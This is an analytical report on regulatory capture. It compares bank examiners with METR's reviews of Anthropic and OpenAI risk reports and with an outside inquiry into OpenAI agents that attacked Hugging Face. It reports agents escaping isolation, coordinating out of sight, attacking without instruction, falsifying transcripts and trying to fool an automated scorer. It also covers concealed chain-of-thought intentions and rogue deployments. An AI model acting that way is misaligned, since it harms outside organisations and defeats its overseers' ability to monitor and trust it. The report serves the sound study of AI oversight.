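Better statistical evidence on closeness between examiners and banks comes from smaller banks. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), the economists Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi compared ratings from federal and state supervisors, who take turns examining the same state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. Because the bank stays the same and cannot choose its examiner, a consistent difference in ratings most likely comes from the supervisors. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly reversed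 these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid government aid.

State supervisors seem to have given more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. The study found no support for the theory that examiners go easy on banks because they hope to work there. But it compared agencies, so it can't show how one examiner changes after years inside one bank.

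### The remedies

In *Testimony on Improving Financial Institution Supervision* (Dudley, 2014), the president of the New York Fed listed its safeguards. Examiners move to another bank after three to five years and spend more time at headquarters. Their appraisals take account of whether they speak up. Teams compare several banks at once, which helps examiners notice when something that seems normal at one bank would be unusual elsewhere. A committee of 16, only three of them from New York, makes the most important decisions.

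Dudley believes that three to five years gives examiners time to understand a bank without losing their independence, but he offered no data. If the supervisor who saw capture within three weeks was right, that is far too long to wait before rotating examiners. Gujarat's three-year limit did not make its auditors reliable, though they also depended on the plants for business. More time at headquarters would probably not have helped Segarra, since headquarters lawyers disagreed with her.

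The committee is the most disputed remedy. Dudley argued that it prevents capture because no single person or regional bank can decide an important matter alone. Beim thought it would do little because the New York Fed already had too much vetting and too few independent thinkers. Segarra's case gives Beim some support, since a committee overruled her and the public still doesn't know what evidence it saw. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee was right about Goldman's policy.

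Beim wanted to bar former regulators from working at any bank for three years. He argued that few examiners join the bank they supervised but many could hope for an offer from another, and he mentioned that Silva had gone to GE Capital. The rules at the time restricted only some moves, and only for one year, and Dudley said he was open to stricter ones (*Senate Democrats blast New York Fed over bank regulation*). The study of state and federal supervisors gives some reason to doubt that job offers are the main problem. A ban could also put off people like Segarra, who had learned what a proper policy looks like by working at other banks.

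Dudley cited as proof of progress that banks now held much more capital against losses. New rules had required the increase, however, so it is weak evidence that examiners had become more independent. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Dudley to invite Beim back to check whether the New York Fed had carried out Beim's recommendations, and Dudley said he would like to think about it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later looked at safeguards against capture. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) criticised the Federal Reserve's Board for not having finished its system for managing risks to its own work, including capture. According to RegReport's *Over objections by bank regulator, GAO makes nine recommendations* (2019), GAO then made nine recommendations to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another federal bank regulator,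 which appeared to disagree with five. The OCC also defended not keeping early drafts of examiners' conclusions, saying the drafts served "little purpose" (American Banker's *OCC needs better processes for avoiding regulatory capture*). Without the drafts, nobody can compare what an examiner first concluded with what the bank was eventually told.

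## METR's reviews of AI developers' risk assessments, 2023–2026

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. Unlike a bank examiner, it has no legal power to make the frontier developers it assesses answer its questions, so it sees only what they agree to show it. It has worked most often with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Between 2023 and 2026 it gained much better access and, less steadily, more freedom to publish.

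### From model tests to risk reviews

METR began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate nonprofit at the end of 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. In March 2023, it reported on tests of GPT-4 and Claude that it had carried out in partnership with their developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The tests measured what the models could do on a computer without human help.

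METR later said that its work on the two models should not be considered an audit, and called the tests informal pilots or research collaborations. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the access that a proper evaluation would need. There was no formal expectation that its results would affect the decision to release a model. In 2024, people who followed the companies' safety work complained that developers were hardly using outside evaluators, and METR's account of its role gave the complaint some support.

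METR never opposed its hosts in the way the Gorleben reviewers opposed nuclear power. It warns that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people, and says the world needs early warnings based on evidence, but Anthropic's leaders warn about much the same thing. METR also worked out an early version of the safety policies that many developers now have, in which a company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. When METR judges whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold in such a policy, it uses a method it helped invent. In this respect it is more like Environmental Defense after the Nano Risk Framework than a campaign group.

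### Donations, tokens and access

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations or risk reviews. It is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals, with some money from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 it announced it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It can't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations that they direct. So METR hardly faces the problem that made Gujarat's auditors unreliable, which was being paid by the plants they inspected.

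The companies give METR free access to their models and free tokens. A token is a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes, and developers usually charge customers per token. METR calls the free supply "significant" and uses it for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. With $71 million in new commitments, METR could probably buy tokens to use the public models, but access to unreleased models and companies' internal data is not for sale.

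METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in the reports they affect. If a staff member used to work for the developer under review, a colleague can take over. The policy is less effective against METR's need to be invited back, because all its staff share that conflict.

### The first reviewed risk report, October 2025

In summer 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It defined sabotage as actions a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or quietly doing bad work on safety research. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and asked METR to comment publicly.

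METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the access Anthropic gave METR. From 20 August, a small METR team could read the full report, an internal Anthropic review of it, and some of the evidence behind an earlier decision about Opus 4's capabilities. The team discussed the material with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. It also asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each item on a checklist of assumptions its judgement would depend on, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability.

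One of these questions led Anthropic to correct a mistake about its own model. Models like Opus 4 can write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to stop writing about bad intentions without giving them up. Anthropic first told METR that Opus 4's training had applied a negligible amount of this pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

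Other checks were more limited. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist, so that it could compare their accounts with those answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account did not differ substantially from Anthropic's answers. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its successive models.

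Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, as their non-disclosure agreement required, and changed nothing. Both sides informally understood that Anthropic was reviewing the text to catch leaks of confidential information, not to approve METR's conclusions. METR also commented on Anthropic's cuts to its own report. It found them small and clearly marked, and thought them reasonable because the missing details could have helped competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models.

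METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It disagreed mainly over whether Opus 4 might have bad intentions that it never wrote down. Anthropic argued that a model this limited could not hide its motives on complex tasks. METR replied that concealment might not need complex planning, because training could make it something like an instinct. This possibility slightly lowered METR's confidence but did not change its conclusion.

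An earlier draft of the review listed 23 problems with Anthropic's report, six of them significant. The published review lists 12, three of them significant, mainly because Anthropic had fixed some of the others. Reviews are supposed to lead to such fixes, but as a result readers saw a stronger safety case than the one Anthropic first wrote. METR did disclose the numbers, unlike the American bank regulator that kept no early drafts.

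### Two drafts and a weak argument

METR published more of this history in its next review, which covered a newer model called Claude Opus 4.6. It assessed a version of Anthropic's sabotage report dated 11 February 2026 and a revised version dated 3 March, and released a separate review of each on 12 March. METR told readers to rely on the first review because it covered the report as Anthropic had originally submitted it. Publishing both reviews lets a company improve its report after a poor review while keeping the poor review on record.

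METR had again read an unredacted version and other internal material, and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main doubt was about Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may then behave better than usual. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

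METR added that its confidence depended partly on Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This was sensible evidence, but Anthropic could not have had it when it decided to release the model. Public release would also be a bad way to establish the safety of a model that might be dangerous.

METR's harshest review, published on 8 May 2026, dealt with another part of Anthropic's argument, on whether its models could automate research and development (R&D). AI that speeds up the development of better AI could make every other risk arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare. Anthropic had concluded in February that the risk of a catastrophe through this route was very low, partly on the basis of a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) thought Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. The survey had too few respondents, its questions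 were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" in its summary. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research well before it could do all of it.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

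The May review also shows that assessing redactions can miss evidence a developer leaves out of its report from the start. Anthropic had not marked any redactions for METR to assess this time, but it relied heavily on internal evidence that it only summarised. METR did not examine whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

In all three reviews, METR criticised the reasoning but accepted the conclusion. A captured assessor might do this, since criticising details makes a reviewer look independent while the developer still gets the result it wants. But an honest assessor would do the same if the risk was low, and METR gave separate reasons for thinking it was. The three reviews alone aren't enough to tell whether METR was captured.

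### Four developers and the silent exit

In late 2025 METR (2025) planned a different kind of assessment, which would look at each company as a whole and combine the results into a public report on the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

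Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chains of thought, and shared private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR also drew on an exercise in which one of its employees had tried to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring. It concluded that AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

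The publication terms were better than before. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. But no company had the right to approve the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made only small corrections and additions in response.

However, METR let any company leave silently until that company had approved the use of its private information. If a fifth developer had joined, seen an unwelcome finding and left, the public report would have looked the same. Suppose five companies join and each has a one-in-five chance of receiving a finding bad enough to make it leave. The chance that at least one leaves is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Readers would then see a report on only the companies with better results and might assume it represented the whole industry.

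A company's option to leave silently can affect a report even when no company uses it. If METR objects to a redaction, the company can leave, and METR then loses both the disputed fact and everything else the company has shared. This gives each company leverage in every argument over wording, without making a threat. But METR could not make anyone take part, and the option may have persuaded four rivals to open their files to it. A report with this weakness was probably more useful than no report.

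METR openly acknowledged that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way. It gave the silent exit as one example. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, so readers were not told that some interesting supporting details had been removed.

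METR stands by its conclusions, and dropping a claim that one can't defend is ordinary good practice. Avoiding comparisons is harder to justify from the public's point of view. Customers and legislators would want to know which company monitors its agents worst, and publishing that would give the company a reason to improve. METR left out comparisons to keep the companies comfortable, but nothing in its account suggests that they demanded this, so by Carpenter and Moss's test the omission might not count as capture.

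One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". This was probably true of the pilot, in which a company could leave without public consequences. It would be less true if customers, investors or governments came to expect a METR review, because a company without one would have to explain why.

### A review that Anthropic could have stopped

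Anthropic published its second general risk report in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, the report ran to 186 pages and raised the company's rating of the risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR's review of the section on this risk appeared on 20 October 2026, and Anthropic had the right to veto it.

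A year earlier, the two sides had understood Anthropic's review of METR's text as a check for leaks, so a full veto was a step backwards. Anthropic didn't use the veto, but readers can learn little about how a veto works from one published review, because they wouldn't hear about a review that the company had blocked. An assessor who knows that the host can stop publication also has a reason to write what the host will allow.

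METR's review of another section of the same Anthropic report came out two weeks later and describes different terms. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR had set out this approach to transparency in a post of 14 October.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

That second review was part of a much larger project. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on a small AI news site, reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people and included some fifteen staff interviews. The team studied data on computing power, headcount, AI use and unreleased models' test results. METR took no payment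 but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse the data.

On 5 November METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only "well-specified" tasks, which have clear instructions and easily checked results. METR considered it very uncertain and said the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)).

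The main measurement came from an index that combines many test results into one score. Anthropic has its own version. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the bottom of that range represents hardly any acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that the difference arose either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less specialised for tests than its competitors' models.

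METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in computing power. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra year of progress made each year, and without its help Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate. Researchers told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant and that it was not yet doing research on its own, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

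Employees had claimed far more in informal Slack polls, where those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered quickly and because one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount (Infobae). An assessor who wanted a dramatic result could have given these polls much more weight.

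METR also listed reasons why its estimate could be wrong. The index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look fast. The estimate could be too low if AI takes over more of the research and speeds it up further.

In July, METR's Thomas Kwa had already tried to estimate some of this from public figures. He noted that Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that AI had at least doubled the average researcher's output there, provided that the new code was as good and as concise as the old (Kwa, 2026), but warned that others at METR disagreed. His result covered only individual output. To measure how quickly the models were improving, METR needed the scores of models that Anthropic had not released.

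### The threshold and the factor of two

METR was more critical of what Anthropic had told the public in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

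Anthropic's public report acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

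The public sentence agreed with Anthropic's best guess, but it gave readers little sign that the company's estimate was so close to two, or that the company thought it might already have passed two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Nobody could have found this discrepancy without reading both versions, so it is a good example of how the public can benefit when a reviewer has access.

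It is also the best evidence so far that METR's dependence on Anthropic's goodwill had not compromised its judgement. For the first time in this series of reviews, METR disputed something close to a main conclusion. It did so publicly, in the month when Anthropic planned to hold its initial public offering.

The headline figure is weaker evidence of independence because it was not clearly bad news for Anthropic. Investors may like to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast, and the figure supported chief executive Dario Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down. The finding that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration did not help the company in either way.

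METR's staff don't seem to have been looking for a large number either. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, which surprised him. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt, of METR's technical staff, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read her colleagues' report and thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

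### The missing evidence

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

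METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together. This makes the redactions a bigger problem, because other experts could well have reached a different conclusion if they had seen the evidence. A summary might have been enough if the evidence had clearly supported one conclusion. METR conceded that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should (Infobae).

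Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day the report appeared. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the company had "redacted a lot" and made METR's work harder to check. He said the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

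The second reason is serious, because publishing a technique that speeds up AI research in a report on the dangers of fast AI research would be self-defeating. But a company protecting its lead over competitors would cut the same passages as one protecting the public. McCandlish says that Anthropic had both aims, so outsiders can't tell whether it cut more than safety required.

Neither reason rules out showing the full evidence to a second evaluator or a government institute under the same duty of confidentiality. That reviewer could then say whether it would have reached the same conclusions, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings. Agreement would not prove METR right, since interpreting the evidence takes judgement, but a sharp disagreement would be worth knowing about.

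The redactions matter most for predictions about the coming year. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. It said it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis. Governments deciding how urgently to act would probably want that analysis more than any other part of the report.

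McCandlish said that this work was separate from Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators and began well before it, but that it showed why such evaluators are a good idea. He also promised that Anthropic would, in the following weeks, publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing, including where it stood against its safety policy. That analysis could fill some of the gaps in METR's report, although Anthropic would again decide which ones.

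## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack without any person telling them to.

OpenAI then let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who took part under a contract with METR. METR's risk reviews had mostly dealt with possible future harm, but OpenAI's agents had already harmed another company, which reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI therefore had more to lose from what the investigators found.

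### METR's proposal for incident investigations

On 28 July METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and it wanted companies to log such cases systematically. Independent researchers would investigate the most serious cases themselves, or at least review the company's own investigation in depth.

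The investigators would establish which safeguards were running and whether the agents deceived people, worked together, or would have done worse in other circumstances. They would also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause.

METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. They would also read complete transcripts (the records of what each agent did and how it reasoned), interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. The most thorough investigations would include experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower ones could give the public basic facts sooner.

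### The agreement with OpenAI

A day later, the investigators and OpenAI agreed on a narrow inquiry. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the investigators were to spend two days at OpenAI and answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test they were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour.

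OpenAI had asked for the question about the test. The question was fair, because an estimated 30–40% of the programs in the test are impossible to break into in the intended way, and the investigators found that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. But it drew attention to a flaw in the test, and there was no matching question about flaws in OpenAI's safeguards.

OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The investigators' own evidence supported the end date, but checking the start date was outside their remit.

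The agreement left out:

- the agents' use of unsanctioned message boards during training, which OpenAI dated back to May;
- the break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July;
- attacks on other targets, unless they were a step towards attacking Hugging Face;
- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances;
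- how training had produced the behaviour, and how to correct it;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how far the security breach extended;
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies;
- the accuracy of OpenAI's own report on the incident.

Readers could therefore learn a good deal about how the agents behaved, but not whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

News in September suggested that these limits mattered. Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and many other sites, and that OpenAI had not disclosed this (The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*). The US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 9 September, quoting an employee who had told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. An inquiry into the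 broader pattern might have revealed some of this earlier.

### How two days became six

At first OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts it had selected and a partial record of the agents' messages. When they asked for more, they received about 200 further transcripts and a full copy of the main message board, which arrived late on the last day. They had to leave their unfinished draft on the premises until OpenAI sent it to them the next morning. In the version they submitted that evening, they said they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data were.

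OpenAI invited the outside investigators back for 5 and 6 August. Before this visit, the investigators proposed a wider set of data that would show whether they had seen all the relevant activity. They were also willing to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI preferred that option, saying the data would take substantial time to collect.

On their second visit, the investigators measured how much of the agents' activity their transcripts covered. They took 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. A report based on them could have missed more than two-thirds of the events.

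OpenAI invited the investigators back for a third visit on 15 and 16 August and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. It had chosen the transcripts with a simple search whose terms the investigators knew. This time they could link 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in their data. They estimated that they had only a little over 90% of the activity on the message board, because many transcripts still had small gaps.

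The third visit changed the investigators' findings as well as their confidence in them. They learned that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained false entries, all apparently small tests. If the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, its report would probably have missed this.

OpenAI deserves some credit for supplying the extra data, but it also had good reasons to do so. It had agreed at the outset that the investigators could publicly describe the scope and terms of their work, and it would have been embarrassing if they had reported seeing less than a third of the relevant activity. OpenAI had also announced that METR would assess the incident, so it could not have dropped the project unnoticed. An organisation that could end a review quietly would have had less reason to supply the missing data.

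The investigators could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the experiments METR had proposed to test how the model behaves in similar situations. The investigators could interview staff, and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

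### An OpenAI model as research assistant

METR, which is funded mainly by donations, took no fee for the inquiry, but OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its models, worth about $400,000. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so three people could not read them all in six days. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, and by the end OpenAI let them process up to 400 million tokens a minute.

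GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues warn that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

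A bias like Kwak's cultural capture could thus enter through a tool that the host supplied, even if the investigators stayed detached. They spot-checked the tool's work, but it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and they had to trust much of it. With more time, they could have read more themselves. They might also have caught some errors by repeating part of the analysis with another developer's model, although OpenAI might have objected to sending its transcripts to a competitor.

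### Who controlled the text

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the inquiry. Most of what the investigators learned was non-public, so OpenAI could have removed most of their findings, but it cut much less. The private report contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context on how the main model was trained and used.

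The two sides tried to agree on wording to tell readers about each redaction. The report opens by stating that, beyond the redactions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. If that is right, the agreed scope kept far more from the public than the redactions did. In METR's later study of Anthropic's research, the redactions were a bigger problem than the scope.

OpenAI also commented on matters unrelated to secrecy. Between 2 and 24 August it sent several rounds of feedback, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Such feedback can make a report more accurate, milder or both. Readers can't tell how much of each happened here without seeing the earlier drafts.

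### What the inquiry added to OpenAI's account

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. The report drew partly on the outside inquiry, but OpenAI's staff were still investigating while the outsiders worked, so some of the same findings might have come out without the inquiry. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

The inquiry changed the explanation of why the agents attacked. In July OpenAI had reported that they broke into Hugging Face to steal the test solutions, according to The Decoder. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many were already very confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little use for legitimate solutions. A company that only guarded its answer keys better would therefore leave the main motive in place.

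The investigators also checked whether the agents had tried to deceive people. They found a few attempts to deceive Hugging Face, but the agents' stated reasons for tampering with their transcripts always concerned the automated scorer. This is somewhat reassuring, and more believable coming from outsiders than from OpenAI alone. Other findings were less flattering. Agents understood that the attack was out of bounds and joined it anyway. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

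### The incentive to stay invited

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They say these concerns "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but that they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

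This motive isn't purely selfish. Suppose developers would invite outsiders to investigate five of the next ten serious incidents, but only four if the current report included one harsh paragraph. An investigator who cared only about informing the public might reasonably drop the paragraph, because a whole inquiry would tell people more. But the same argument will apply to the harsh paragraph in every later report, and if investigators accept it each time, the public will never read any of those paragraphs.

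A host can benefit from this without asking for anything. One footnote is not enough to show capture, but METR had made a similar admission about its Frontier Risk Report in May, so the pressure seems to be a regular part of its work with developers.

The footnote is candid, but it does not identify the judgement calls, so readers cannot tell where the report may have been softened or by how much. METR could partly solve this by letting a reviewer who does not need OpenAI's goodwill compare the drafts in confidence and say publicly whether the changes mattered.

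Some evidence also suggests that the investigators were not especially timid. They twice told OpenAI that its data were inadequate, and they published a long account of what they could not establish. Their relationship with OpenAI survived, and in October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one of Redwood's had stress-tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found new vulnerabilities. Perhaps criticism reduces an assessor's access less than the investigators feared, or perhaps they had softened the August report just enough to keep theirs.

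### Was it independent?

The case against calling the inquiry independent is that OpenAI decided whom to let in, which dates to cover and which data to hand over. It also had to agree to the questions, could cut the text, and can decline to invite METR next time, yet it can tell the public that outsiders have examined the incident. Blumenthal's letter called the inquiry an "independent audit" but also asked whether OpenAI had restricted the information available to it. The inquiry excluded the safeguards, which people usually expect a safety audit to cover.

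Two experts quoted by the news site Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so at OpenAI's discretion. They thought the breach was less severe than a plane crash, but still serious and unlikely to be the last. They called for a federal body that could investigate serious AI incidents and compel companies to provide documents and testimony.

The obvious model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. By law it can examine the wreckage and demand records and testimony, so a blunt report won't keep it from investigating the next crash. Engineers from the airline and the aircraft's manufacturer help with the technical work, but the board decides what to investigate and publishes its own conclusions.

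Legal powers would not solve everything. The New York Fed's examiners had such powers, and one of them still worried about making Goldman Sachs less forthcoming. A new federal body would also need people who understand frontier models, and many such people work for AI companies or for groups such as METR. The two experts wanted the federal body to work with METR, so they were objecting to a system in which outsiders can investigate only if the company consents.

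Wijk and colleagues argue that bringing in independent researchers early is very valuable, and that the inquiry "sets an excellent precedent". Their report came out about six weeks after the attack, whereas a major air crash investigation often takes a year or more. According to the two experts, no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts, so the realistic alternative in August was OpenAI's account alone. The inquiry was clearly better than that, because it corrected the explanation of the attack, exposed the falsified transcripts and got OpenAI to produce much better data.

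A limited inquiry could still do harm if it made officials think they need not act, as the unions and campaign groups feared the Nano Risk Framework would. So far there is little sign of this. Blumenthal sent his questions two weeks after the report appeared. On 30 September METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony that covered industry-wide patterns as well as the Hugging Face incident. The August report's narrow scope did not stop METR from discussing the wider problem elsewhere.

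### METR's inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

A precedent can also lower expectations if other developers offer an equally narrow inquiry and cite OpenAI's. The next inquiry, at Anthropic, had broader terms. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it was planning an independent review with METR, and on 9 September it announced that they had signed an agreement.

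Anthropic promised METR wide access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and said its employees could share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, compared with the two days OpenAI had originally planned. Both Anthropic and METR must agree to extend it, so Anthropic could in principle end the work after eight weeks, although it said it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

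The inquiry led Anthropic to a fourth incident before METR reported anything. Anthropic had found the first three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained evidence of the fourth incident, from January. METR will investigate it along with the others. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. An assessor who asks for complete records can help before reading them, because the host has to search its own records to provide them.

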